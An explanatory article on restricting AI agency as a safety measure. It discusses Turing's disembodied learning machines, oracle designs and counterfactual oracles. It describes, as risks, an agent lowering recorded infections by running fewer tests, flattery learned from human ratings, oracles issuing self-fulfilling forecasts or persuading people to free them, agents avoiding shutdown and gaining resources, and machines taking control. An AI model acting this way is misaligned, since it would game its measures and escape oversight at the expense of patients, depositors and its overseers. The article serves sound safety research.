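# Restricted-Agency AI as a Safety Alternative to Autonomous Systems

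## What it means to restrict an AI system's agency

Restricted-agency AI is an AI system whose designers deliberately limit what it can do, decide or aim at, however capable its reasoning. The hope is that people can use the system's knowledge while making the decisions themselves. The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In a 1948 report, Alan Turing distinguished "controlling" machinery, which only handles information, from "active" machinery, such as a bulldozer. The idea matters now because the leading AI companies are moving in the opposite direction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says these companies want to build generalist agents that plan and act by themselves across almost every task a person can do. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on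 an alternative called Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals of its own.

Before restricting agency one has to know what it consists of, and the vocabulary here is a mess.

### Agents, agency and autonomy

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents two current ones. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A product could satisfy one definition without the other, because OpenAI's concerns who does the work and Anthropic's concerns what controls the method. A workable definition based on what they share is that an agent chooses and carries out actions over several steps to reach a goal.

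Philosophers often set a stricter standard for agency. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) classify a bacterium steering towards food as a basic agent but exclude present AI systems because their objectives come from their designers. This distinction matters little for safety, since a program can delete the wrong database whether or not its objective is authentically its own.

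LawZero's analysis is more useful for deciding which parts of agency to restrict. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only show a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send e-mails, query databases and run code. Bengio and colleagues offer a person with locked-in syndrome as the limiting case, intelligent but with no affordances at all. However, most people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking. Even a very limited means of communication can convey a great deal, including when an AI system is only allowed to answer questions.

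Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about outcomes and to favour behaviour that brings the preferred ones about. One can test for it by checking whether a system's behaviour favours one of two otherwise equal outcomes. A chess engine, for example, favours winning. A classifier that sorts X-ray images into "healthy" and "ill" has no such preference if its developers score it only on the probability it gave to the correct label. If they count one of the labels double, it acquires a preference by Fornasiere and colleagues' definition. That preference is only about labels and is a long way from a plan, but it gives an idea of how slight goal-directedness can be.

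A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence (the ability to learn, remember and reason from what it knows), affordances (the means to affect the world) and goal-directedness. Taking away any one of them should therefore lower the risk. Even a highly intelligent system cannot act on its goals without affordances, and without goals it has no particular outcome to pursue. LawZero plans to limit affordances and goal-directedness while letting intelligence grow. Developers can also limit intelligence, as they do when they build narrow systems for a single medical task, but this gives up the broad knowledge people wanted from AI.

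Autonomy is different from agency, although many writers use the two words interchangeably. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent that has a browser, a file system and the ability to run code, but must ask its user before it does anything, has more agency and less autonomy. Autonomy is therefore partly a design choice and doesn't have to rise with capability. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) grades autonomy on a scale that rises as users give less input and developers write less of the code themselves.

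### How a text predictor becomes an agent

The same language model can fall almost anywhere on these scales, depending on how developers train it and what software they put around it.

Developers first train a neural network to make predictions. They give it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it predicts wrongly. A language model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces what developers call a base model.

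The model then goes through post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. One common kind bases the reward on people's judgements of the model's answers. Another, which developers use for mathematics and programming, bases it on whether the answer is verifiably correct.

Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a base model, taken purely as a predictor of text, has no goals. It can still behave as though it had some, because it learned from text written by people with goals. If it is given the opening of a story about a salesman who must close a deal by Friday, its continuation will likely include salesmanship. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds to this tendency by rewarding answers for their effect on the person judging them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested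 AI Predictor*, call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that training produces without the designers having specified it. Flattery is a common example. Agreeable answers earn better ratings, so the model learns to agree with users even though no developer programmed it to.

A trained model only turns an input into an output. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model's output names a tool and gives instructions for using it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the output marks the task as finished or the loop reaches a limit. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that even a base model, trained without reinforcement learning, can act this way. If the scaffold includes the goal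 in the input at every step, the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written.

### Four things that designers can restrict

The simplest way to restrict an AI system's agency is to limit its outputs. Designers can allow it to return only text, or only a number between 0 and 1, and deny it access to e-mail, code execution and motors. Confining a system to the internet barely restricts it because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely. No limit on outputs eliminates a system's influence as long as somebody reads its answers, because readers act on what they read.

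Designers can also keep the system's outputs rich but change who carries out its proposals. Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, and the user has less to do at each successive level. Their running example uses the same model, tools and request at all five levels.

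An outside observer has a much harder time seeing what training rewards. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues set a condition called consequence invariance, which requires that training never reward a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The training signal depends instead on a fixed body of data and the designers' starting assumptions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fails this condition because it rewards a rater's approval, which is itself an effect of the answer.

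Another way to restrict agency is to limit how long a system runs and how long it remembers. Pursuing a goal over weeks requires a record of the goal and of progress toward it. In the 2025 version of the Scientist AI plan, every query therefore gets a fresh instance of the system with no memory of earlier queries, and identical queries get the same result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system can easily become an agent if its outputs and new observations are fed into the next query. A related measure is to cap how far ahead a system can plan.

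### One hospital, four machines

Suppose a hospital wants fewer infections on its surgical wards.

An oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. For example, an infection-control nurse might enter a ward's figures and ask why infections rose in March. The oracle answers that the most likely cause is that patients now keep their urinary catheters for longer, and then does nothing until someone asks another question.

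Tool AI computes and displays options or plans, which people then carry out or reject. For a hospital trying to reduce infections, it would analyze the hospital's records and list half a dozen measures, with the cost of each and the number of infections each should prevent. It might also draft a new cleaning rota. The hospital might then choose two of the measures, which its staff would carry out.

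A goal-free predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a claim that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day in 2030, for which the predictor returns 0.05. A hospital nurse would have to submit a statement such as "if the ward removes catheters after two days, infections will be a fifth lower by June", and might get back 0.6. The predictor's answers are not biased towards fewer infections. If the nurse asks whether *recorded* infections would fall if the laboratory ran half as many tests, it will return a probability close to 1. That answer is correct, but the change would not help patients, and the hospital has to recognise that it would be a terrible policy.

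An autonomous agent in a hospital might be given the goal of lowering the infection rate, along with the passwords to the hospital's systems. It could then work for months without anyone approving each step, reading records, changing the rota, ordering disinfectant, messaging surgeons, and trying something else when the rate doesn't move. If success is measured by the recorded rate, the agent could also succeed by running fewer tests, which would lower that rate without preventing any infections.

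Safety researchers worry about autonomy because nobody knows how to specify an agent's goals in a way that rules out unwanted behaviour, and because an autonomous agent acts before a person can object. The risk is greater with highly capable agents, because avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help them achieve almost any goal.

The four machines can't be ranked simply from safe to dangerous, because a system can be restricted in one respect and not in another. The oracle has no tools, but training can still give it goals. If its developers trained it on managers' ratings, its answers will drift towards what managers like to hear. If they trained it on the recorded infection rate that followed its advice, it may well recommend fewer tests, which would lower that rate. By contrast, a script that reads the laboratory results every night and e-mails the ward when the count passes ten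 has tools and runs for years without supervision, but it only follows one fixed routine.

The predictor's designers have restricted what training rewards, but this does not limit what the surrounding software does. A scaffold could query the predictor about thousands of possible measures and carry out whichever scored best. The hospital would then have an agent again, even though the predictor at its centre has no goals. Restrictions on memory can also be incomplete, since a system that starts afresh with every query will still encounter its own earlier advice if the nurses have copied it into the patients' notes. Calling a system "restricted" therefore conveys very little unless we know which restriction is meant and how the system's makers have set the other three.

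### Coherence, stability and usefulness

A restricted design has to pass three tests before it counts as a safer alternative to agents. One is coherence, meaning whether intelligence can be separated from agency at all. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give reasons to doubt that it can. They argue that acting, and finding that the result differs from what one expected, is a primary way of learning, and they regard agency as a core element of how AI systems become more intelligent. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Fornasiere and colleagues reply in effect with the laws of physics, which predict where a planet will be but have no goals. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Chai and Railton are describing how a system acquires intelligence, and a system could learn from the many results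 of human action that people have already written down. Chai and Railton also mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a system that people don't usually count as an agent, so the separation evidently works in a narrow field, though whether it works for general intelligence is still an open question.

A restriction is stable if it survives use and competition. A short program that runs a predictor in a loop is enough to turn it into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues think commercial and military competition already favors more autonomous systems. Restrictions can also erode without anyone deciding to lift them. A ward manager who has to approve forty proposals an hour, and approves them all, is in practice only an observer, despite having the formal power to refuse.

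Usefulness is whether the restricted machine still delivers the benefits people wanted from it, and it varies a great deal from task to task. A hospital with enough staff to act on good advice might get most of the benefit from an oracle or a predictor. But a driverless taxi, as Chai and Railton observe, could never serve the public efficiently if the passenger had to specify every action on the way.

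## Turing's machines, educated without a body

Alan Turing, the English mathematician whose 1936 paper on computable numbers laid the foundations of computer science, argued between 1947 and 1952 that people could build machines that think. Most of the machines he described could not move. They took in typed messages or positions on a game board, gave back answers or moves, and learned from a teacher. They resemble restricted-agency AI in that they combine, at least on paper, a great deal of intelligence with very few ways to act on the world. Apart from the missing body, though, his texts give little support for treating him as the founder of that approach.

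### Machinery that only handles information

Turing wrote the report *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, the British institute where he had designed an early computer. Copeland reprints the report in *The Essential Turing* (2004) and calls it effectively the first manifesto of AI. Turing used the term "controlling" for machines that only handle information, and he included the telephone and the electronic computers of the 1940s among them. He thought the brain was probably a controlling machine too.

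Turing added that, in practice, one can make the physical effects of controlling machinery as small as one likes, until the random motion of molecules starts to garble the signal. This condition restricts a machine's physical force but not its influence. For example, a telephone has very little physical effect, but a general can use it to order an attack.

Turing's war work is a good example. He was the principal designer of the bombe, a machine that helped British codebreakers read messages enciphered on the German Enigma machine. The bombe had no weapons, and its results went to people at desks. Copeland cites the historian Harry Hinsley's estimate that the work of Turing and his colleagues shortened the war in Europe by at least two years.

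### A brain with almost no body

In the 1948 report, Turing wrote that the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine was probably to replace every part of a man with machinery. The machine would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, plus an electronic brain that might stay in one place and control the body from a distance. It would need to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and Turing admitted that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". Even then it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. He dropped the plan as too slow and impracticable.

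Some of Turing's colleagues thought the idea was ridiculous. Proudfoot's *Child machines* quotes their joke that he was going to "infest the countryside" with a robot that lived on twigs and scrap iron.

The remark about danger is the closest Turing comes to a safety argument for leaving out the body. But he was describing the danger of a huge object loose among pedestrians, like a runaway lorry. He did not suggest that the machine might pursue its own aims against people's wishes, and in judging the plan he mentioned only speed and practicality.

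Turing proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do with, at most, organs of sight, speech and hearing. He listed five suitable fields for it to think about: games such as chess and poker, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography, and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they require little contact with the outside world, and translation and mathematics shared that advantage to a lesser extent. A chess machine needs only "eyes" that can tell positions apart on a special board and a way to announce its moves. He advised limiting mathematics to branches that make little use of diagrams.

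Turing expected cryptography to be the most rewarding field, because he thought a codebreaker's problem closely resembles a physicist's. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the key for a particular day to a physical constant that the physicist must determine. A machine that could do this would infer hidden laws from evidence without running experiments, which is roughly what people now want from a purely predictive AI.

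Turing thought learning languages would be the most impressive of the five, because it is the most human, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. He was wrong about that, since language models have learned to write and translate dozens of languages from text, without a body. This is encouraging for the idea that intelligence can be separated from agency, because the ability Turing thought most in need of a body mainly required an enormous amount of text, though the people who wrote that text had bodies.

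### Teaching by pleasure and pain

A machine without a body would have to get its experience from a teacher. Turing thought it unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has had about twenty years of contact with other people. He called such contact "interference", his term for any outside influence that changes how a machine behaves. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine" that suitable interference can organise.

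Turing tried this out on what he called a P-type machine. *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) describes it as a Turing machine (the abstract computer of his 1936 paper) without a tape and with two extra inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain. Its table of instructions starts out largely incomplete, and training fills it in.

The machine is always in one of *N* numbered situations. Each situation has an action and leads to one of two next situations, depending on whether a certain digit is 0 or 1. From situation *s*, the next situation is the remainder when 2*s* (for a 0) or 2*s* + 1 (for a 1) is divided by *N*. The digit can come from a memory unit, a "sense" line that the teacher sets, or an entry that the machine learns. Turing's small example has five situations, and a remainder of zero counts as situation 5.

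| Situation | Source of the digit | Visible action | Next if 0 | Next if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned entry | A | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Learned entry | B (and sets the memory unit to 1) | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Learned entry | B | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Sense line | A (and sets the memory unit to 0) | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Memory unit | C | 5 | 1 |

Every learned entry begins as uncertain (U). When the machine reaches an uncertain entry, it picks 0 or 1 at random, acts on the choice, and records it as tentative (T). It repeats that choice whenever it returns to the same situation. Pain from the teacher changes all the tentative entries back to uncertain, while pleasure makes them permanently definite (D). Turing suggested writing tentative entries in pencil and definite ones in ink.

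Turing printed a short sample of the machine's behaviour. The version below follows his rules, with U for a fresh random choice, T for a tentative entry and S for the sense line.

| Step | Situation | Source | Digit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | U | 0 | B |
| 2 | 1 | U | 1 | A |
| 3 | 3 | T | 0 | B |
| 4 | 1 | T | 1 | A |
| 5 | 3 | T | 0 | B |
| 6 | 1 | T | 1 | A |
| 7 (pain) | 3 | T | 0 | B |
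| 8 | 1 | U | 0 | A |
| 9 | 2 | U | 0 | B |
| 10 | 4 | S | 1 | A |
| 11 | 4 | S | 1 | A |
| 12 | 4 | S | 0 | A |
| 13 | 3 | U | 1 | B |
| 14 | 2 | T | 0 | B |

The machine starts in situation 3, draws a 0 and moves to situation 1. There it draws a 1, which takes it back to situation 3. It records both draws as tentative entries, so it repeats this loop, producing BABABA, and would continue forever without intervention. At the seventh step the teacher applies pain, which erases both entries. The machine then has to draw again in situation 1. It gets a 0, which takes it out of the loop to situation 2 and then situation 4. The teacher's sense line keeps it there for two more steps and then releases it. When it returns to situation 3, it has to draw again because the old entry was erased, and it gets a 1.

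(The sample in Copeland's edition, which sets out the steps from left to right, doesn't quite fit the rules as it stands. The row of sources lacks its first U, the digits beside the first five T's are all 0 when they should alternate, and the random digits only work if one reads each of them a column further to the right. *How AI looks like in 1948?*, a blog post with a reconstruction of the first ten steps, also reports a mismatch. The situations and visible actions are correct.)

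The sample shows how imprecise pain is as a way to teach the machine. It erased every tentative entry, including any that were harmless, and didn't indicate what to do instead. With two new random draws, the machine had a one in four chance of going straight back into the same loop. Pleasure is just as indiscriminate, and giving it at the wrong moment is worse, because the teacher can't undo it. Under Turing's rules, pain has no effect on a definite entry.

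Turing then worked on paper with a much larger P-type machine, which had about a thousand situations and an external memory. He reported that he had organised it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any program. He first ran it for thousands of steps under continuous pain, which kept its entries uncertain, while he varied the sense lines and watched its visible actions. This let him work out which situation the machine was in at any moment. He next decided which entries would make it universal, and only then started rewarding right choices and punishing wrong ones. He also punished irrelevant choices so that the machine would not get stuck in a cycle of them.

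Turing admitted that the technique was "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was not enough like the way anyone would teach a child. His criticism seems fair, since schoolteachers do not begin by mapping a pupil's brain and deciding what every connection should be. He wanted to program "teaching policies" into a computer, leave the system running, and check on it later like a school inspector, but he found the work too laborious without an electronic machine.

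### How much a reward can carry

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, because this might be easier than simulating an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. He reported teaching one such "child machine" a few things, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify that machine as a P-type.

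Turing's child machine would have no legs, so it could not do chores such as filling the coal scuttle, and it might not have eyes. He thought it could still be educated, because Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

Rewards and punishments alone would not be enough. Turing argued that if a teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text, gets a blow for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. In modern terms, each signal carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Finding one letter out of twenty-six takes nearly five such answers,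 so a pupil who knew only the alphabet would need about 470 for a verse of a hundred letters.

The machine therefore also needs "unemotional" channels through which the teacher can tell it things. Once it can follow a language, it needs far fewer punishments. Developers today divide training in a similar way between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Turing also considered giving the child machine a built-in system of logic. Suppose the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine already holds as well established that everything the teacher says is true. It can infer that it should do its homework, and it would be built so that reaching this conclusion starts the homework. Turing noted that a machine without limbs can only obey rather intellectual orders, and that the important ones settle which rule of logic to apply next. Many steps are permissible at any stage in a proof,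 and choosing well among them distinguishes a brilliant reasoner from a feeble one.

So even a machine that only thinks has to choose what to do next, and Turing expected it to produce some of its own rules for choosing. This is a fairly mild difficulty for anyone who wants intelligence with no agency at all, since preferring one line of proof to another is very different from preferring one state of the world to another.

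Turing's account of the training is more troubling. He described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. People would then be selecting a system for pleasing them without being able to inspect it, which is how LawZero's researchers think implicit agency arises in language models. Leaving the machine without a body does not address this problem.

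Turing also considered a less restricted version. At the end of his 1950 paper, he recommended trying two starting points: an abstract activity such as chess, and lessons in English for a machine with the best sense organs money could buy. Proudfoot reads this as support for an embodied route alongside the disembodied one, and traces later robots back to it, such as Cog, which had a head, arms and hands and learned to reach for objects. Her reading is reasonable for Turing's 1948 plan, which did include a body. But in the 1950 passage he proposed only better senses and speech, and a machine could have both and still be unable to pick anything up.

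### The schoolmaster and the mechanic

Turing (1951) described the machine's education most fully in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. The machine has no hands or feet, does not eat and has no wish to smoke, so it spends its time mostly on chess, Go and perhaps bridge. People type remarks to it and it types back. It keeps a chronological record of everything said to it and everything it has said or played, with indexes for looking things up. To make a choice, it finds similar situations in its past, checks whether the outcome was good or bad, and chooses accordingly.

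A schoolmaster teaches the machine. He should be interested in the project but is not allowed to know the machine's inner workings in detail. The mechanic who built the machine keeps it in running order but is not allowed to teach it. If he suspects a malfunction, he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.

Turing wanted this arrangement to rule out cheating by the mechanic, and said that nobody would bother with it while the work was still experimental. To a reader today, it may look like a safety measure because it separates duties and lets somebody roll the system back. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, quotes Turing's underlying worry that one could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that it simply grew into a structure planned in advance, which Turing considered almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Still, resetting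 the machine would make up for the worst defect of the P-type, which was that punishment could not erase its permanent entries.

The schoolmaster also has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine comes to treat things that have regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable, and things that have accompanied pain as undesirable. Certain signs of the schoolmaster's anger become so ominous that he no longer has to "apply the cane". This is an efficient way to teach, but it makes the machine's behaviour depend on the schoolmaster's moods. The machine has learned to care, in whatever sense a machine can, about its effect on a person. Consequence invariance, the condition that Bengio and colleagues set for a safe predictor, would forbid this kind of training.

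Turing also wanted the machine to have a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s to use in making choices. An experimenter could then secretly fake some of the digits. Suppose he fixes ten of the machine's choices. A truly random tape would produce the same ten choices with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. So if the faked machine turns out well, about one in 1024 machines without faked digits should develop at least as far. Turing warned that this could not be exact, because "degree of development" is subjective and the faked machine might also have been lucky in its other choices. Still, the secret help in this example is limited to ten bits.

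### Tools for developing human ability?

At least one Turing scholar reads him as having proposed something like restricted-agency AI, with machines that have limited agency in the world and serve more as intellectual and educational tools. There is some support for this reading. The machines have almost no physical affordances, education comes up throughout the texts, and in another 1951 broadcast Turing hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines the shape of the human body. Proudfoot reports that he compared the likely results to artificial flowers.

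However, the education Turing described is for the machine. The summary of the 1948 report mentions that human intelligence can only realise its potential through suitable education as an analogy, and the next sentence is about applying a similar teaching process to machines. Out of context, the remark could be mistaken for a statement of purpose. Turing used the Keller example to argue that lacking a body need not hold the machine back, whereas someone proposing a restriction would want the lack of a body to limit it in some respect.

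Turing also did not want the machine to remain under supervision. The 1948 report in Copeland's edition has a section on "discipline" (doing what one is told) and "initiative" (whatever else intelligence requires). One way to add initiative was to let a computer make more and more of its own choices, until its behaviour followed from a few general principles. At that point "interference would no longer be necessary" and the machine would have grown up. In a 1947 lecture, Turing had said that people were treating computers as slaves by giving them only jobs the user understood in every detail. He asked whether it had to be like that, which suggests he did not want machines to remain tools.

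Turing made only a few scattered remarks about what people would gain from thinking machines. He believed that trying to build one would help us find out how we think, a hope that Proudfoot connects with later attempts to test theories of child development on robots. In *A Heretical Theory*, he told intellectuals who feared for their jobs that they would have plenty to do, since they would have to work at understanding what the machines were trying to say and at keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. That work would develop human ability, as playing against a grandmaster develops a weak chess player. But people would have to do it because they had fallen behind, and Turing did not present their improvement as the purpose of the machines, whereas some later designers set out to build computers as aids to thought.

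Turing's machine has only one of the restrictions that designers now discuss, a small number of outputs. It is trained largely through rewards for pleasing a teacher, it remembers its entire life, and its supervision is supposed to lapse as it matures. Turing left out the body because it was expensive, slow to build, and unnecessary for the subjects he had chosen.

### Taking control without hands

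Immediately after describing the schoolmaster and the two keys, Turing asked his listeners to suppose that such machines were possible. He said they would probably soon surpass humans' feeble powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People would therefore have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel about a country that has banned advanced machinery for fear it would supplant people.

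Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this. Copeland finds the vision hackneyed and calls it "comic-strip stuff". In a 2015 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Proudfoot described Turing's attitude as gentle mockery of people's fear of runaway machines, though with a serious edge. She notes that in 1952 Turing thought it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to succeed in his imitation game, where it has to pass for a human in a typed conversation.

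Gonçalves sees a serious purpose behind the jokes. Turing distrusted powerful people, who he thought would resist intelligent machines to keep their dominance, and he insisted that "the masters" were as liable to be replaced as "the servants". Gonçalves reads Turing's vision as partly a warning that humanity is too dominant in nature, and believes Turing hoped the child machines would be powerful enough to affect society.

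The passage can be both joking and serious, and it would be odd to dismiss the prediction merely because Turing enjoyed making it. Its premises are that the machines learn, don't die, and exchange what they know, and its conclusion more or less follows if the machines are good enough and people listen to them. Turing didn't explain how control would pass to them, and "at some stage" is vague about when. But whether the passage is a forecast or satire, its machines are the ones he had just described, with no hands or feet, and he didn't think they needed any to take over.

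In the other 1951 broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing briefly considered deliberately restricting the machines by turning off the power at strategic moments to keep them subservient. Even if this worked, he said, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not say who would choose the moments, or whether a machine that had learned to read its schoolmaster's temper could predict them.

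## Systems that only answer questions

An oracle can only answer questions, so it is more restricted than Turing's machines, which could play chess. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) turned to oracles in *Thinking inside the box* because the general problem of giving a superintelligent system goals it could safely pursue was proving much harder than expected.

An oracle, which only answers questions, seems less dangerous than an agent if its goal is flawed. An agent would act on the flaw itself, whereas someone has to read an oracle's bad answer, believe it and act on it, which leaves time for a second opinion. Much of what people hope to get from advanced AI is knowledge, such as the cause of a disease, so they might not lose very much by restricting it to answering questions.

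Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Physical containment can limit what a machine reaches directly, but not what people do after reading its answers. Even the single goal of answering correctly is a problem, because more computing power or easier questions would help the system achieve it. People also need an oracle most for questions they can't answer themselves, and they would struggle to notice wrong answers to those questions.

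### Forecasts that make themselves true

Answering a question is itself a way of acting. Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of the share of a bank's depositors who will withdraw their money this week. If nobody read a forecast, a tenth of them would withdraw. A published forecast alarms some of the others, so a forecast of *p* leads to withdrawals of

*w*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

If the newspaper does not publish its forecast, 0.1 is correct. Publishing a forecast of *p* changes the event's probability to 0.1 + 0.8*p*, so a forecast of 0.1 leads to a probability of 0.18, and a forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.82. A published forecast is correct only when *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which gives 0.2*p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5.

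Now suppose the oracle earns more reward for a smaller squared error. The squared error is (0.2*p* − 0.1)², which is zero only when *p* is 0.5. Publishing 0.5 therefore earns the highest reward, and half the depositors withdraw. The forecast is exactly right, but it caused four out of five of those withdrawals.

An oracle can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without any cunning. Suppose it publishes the share that withdrew the previous week, and conditions are the same each week. Its forecasts start at 0.1, then rise to 0.18 and 0.244, and the distance to 0.5 shrinks by a fifth every week. After ten forecasts, withdrawals have reached about 46%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined several more serious learning procedures and found that they also end at or near a self-fulfilling forecast.

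Things get worse when the forecast concerns a yes-or-no event. Forecasters usually earn their scores under a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to whoever reports their real beliefs. That guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and the actual probability becomes

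*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

In this example, a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the bank will collapse would prove accurate if made. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster receives twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82, so the rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a sound bank to a probable collapse. An honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of only 0.52 because the outcome is less certain.

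But the AI gets its highest expected score by announcing that a run is certain, not by publishing any of the three forecasts. The announcement raises the actual probability to 94.6%, so the expected score is 2 × 0.946 − 1, or about 0.89. That forecast is false, and publishing it almost guarantees a run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen after publishing it.

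Sometimes no honest forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A prediction above 70% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a prediction of 70% or below leaves the risk at 90%. The most accurate prediction is therefore exactly 70%, but these patients then don't get the extra care, and more of them die than if the predictor had given a less accurate forecast above 70%.

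A self-negating forecast can be useful. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely a trusted forecaster's market predictions are to be self-negating instead of self-fulfilling. Self-negating predictions would be a nuisance for an investor, but *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that stop themselves from coming true.

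The effects could also be stranger than a bank run. *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a prediction could lead people into strategies they would never otherwise have tried. Whether a purely predictive AI would do this depends on how self-fulfilling such outlandish predictions are and whether the AI could find them. The post concedes that the first is very hard to judge.

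### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that are meant to work even for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. It assumes the worst case, in which the oracle would get its maximum reward by gaining its freedom and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to free it.

A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. After it answers, a random event may occur, with a small probability ε. If the event occurs, the answer is "erased", meaning no person ever sees it, and an automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the event doesn't occur, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

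Let *o* be the answer, *F* the quantity it predicts, and *S*(*F*, *o*) the accuracy score. *I* is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*)

and the expected reward for giving the answer *o* is

E[*R* | *o*] = ε · E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erased] + (1 − ε) · 0

Readers affect the world only in the second term, and that term is zero whatever they do. In the first term there are no readers, so *F* does not depend on *o*. With the squared error as the score, *S* = −(*F* − *o*)², the expected reward becomes

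E[*R* | *o*] = −ε · (Var[*F* | erased] + (E[*F* | erased] − *o*)²)

The oracle can't change the variance, so it does best by answering E[*F* | erased], the average outcome when nobody reads the answer, because that makes the last bracket zero. Since ε multiplies every term, making erasures rare lowers the reward but doesn't change which answer is best.

In the bank example, withdrawals are 0.1 whenever an erasure occurs, so the expected reward is −ε(0.1 − *o*)². An answer of 0.1 has an expected reward of 0, while the panic-inducing 0.5 now has one of −0.16ε. The oracle would gain no reward by persuading readers to give it more power, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads its answer.

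The argument does need the erasure to be truly random. If the answer could affect the chance of erasure, or tamper with the automated scoring, readers might matter again. It also treats the oracle as a system that really does pursue this reward, and training doesn't reliably produce the goals its designers had in mind, as implicit agency in language models shows. (Consequence invariance, the condition for a safe predictor that Bengio and colleagues set, applies a similar idea to the whole of training.)

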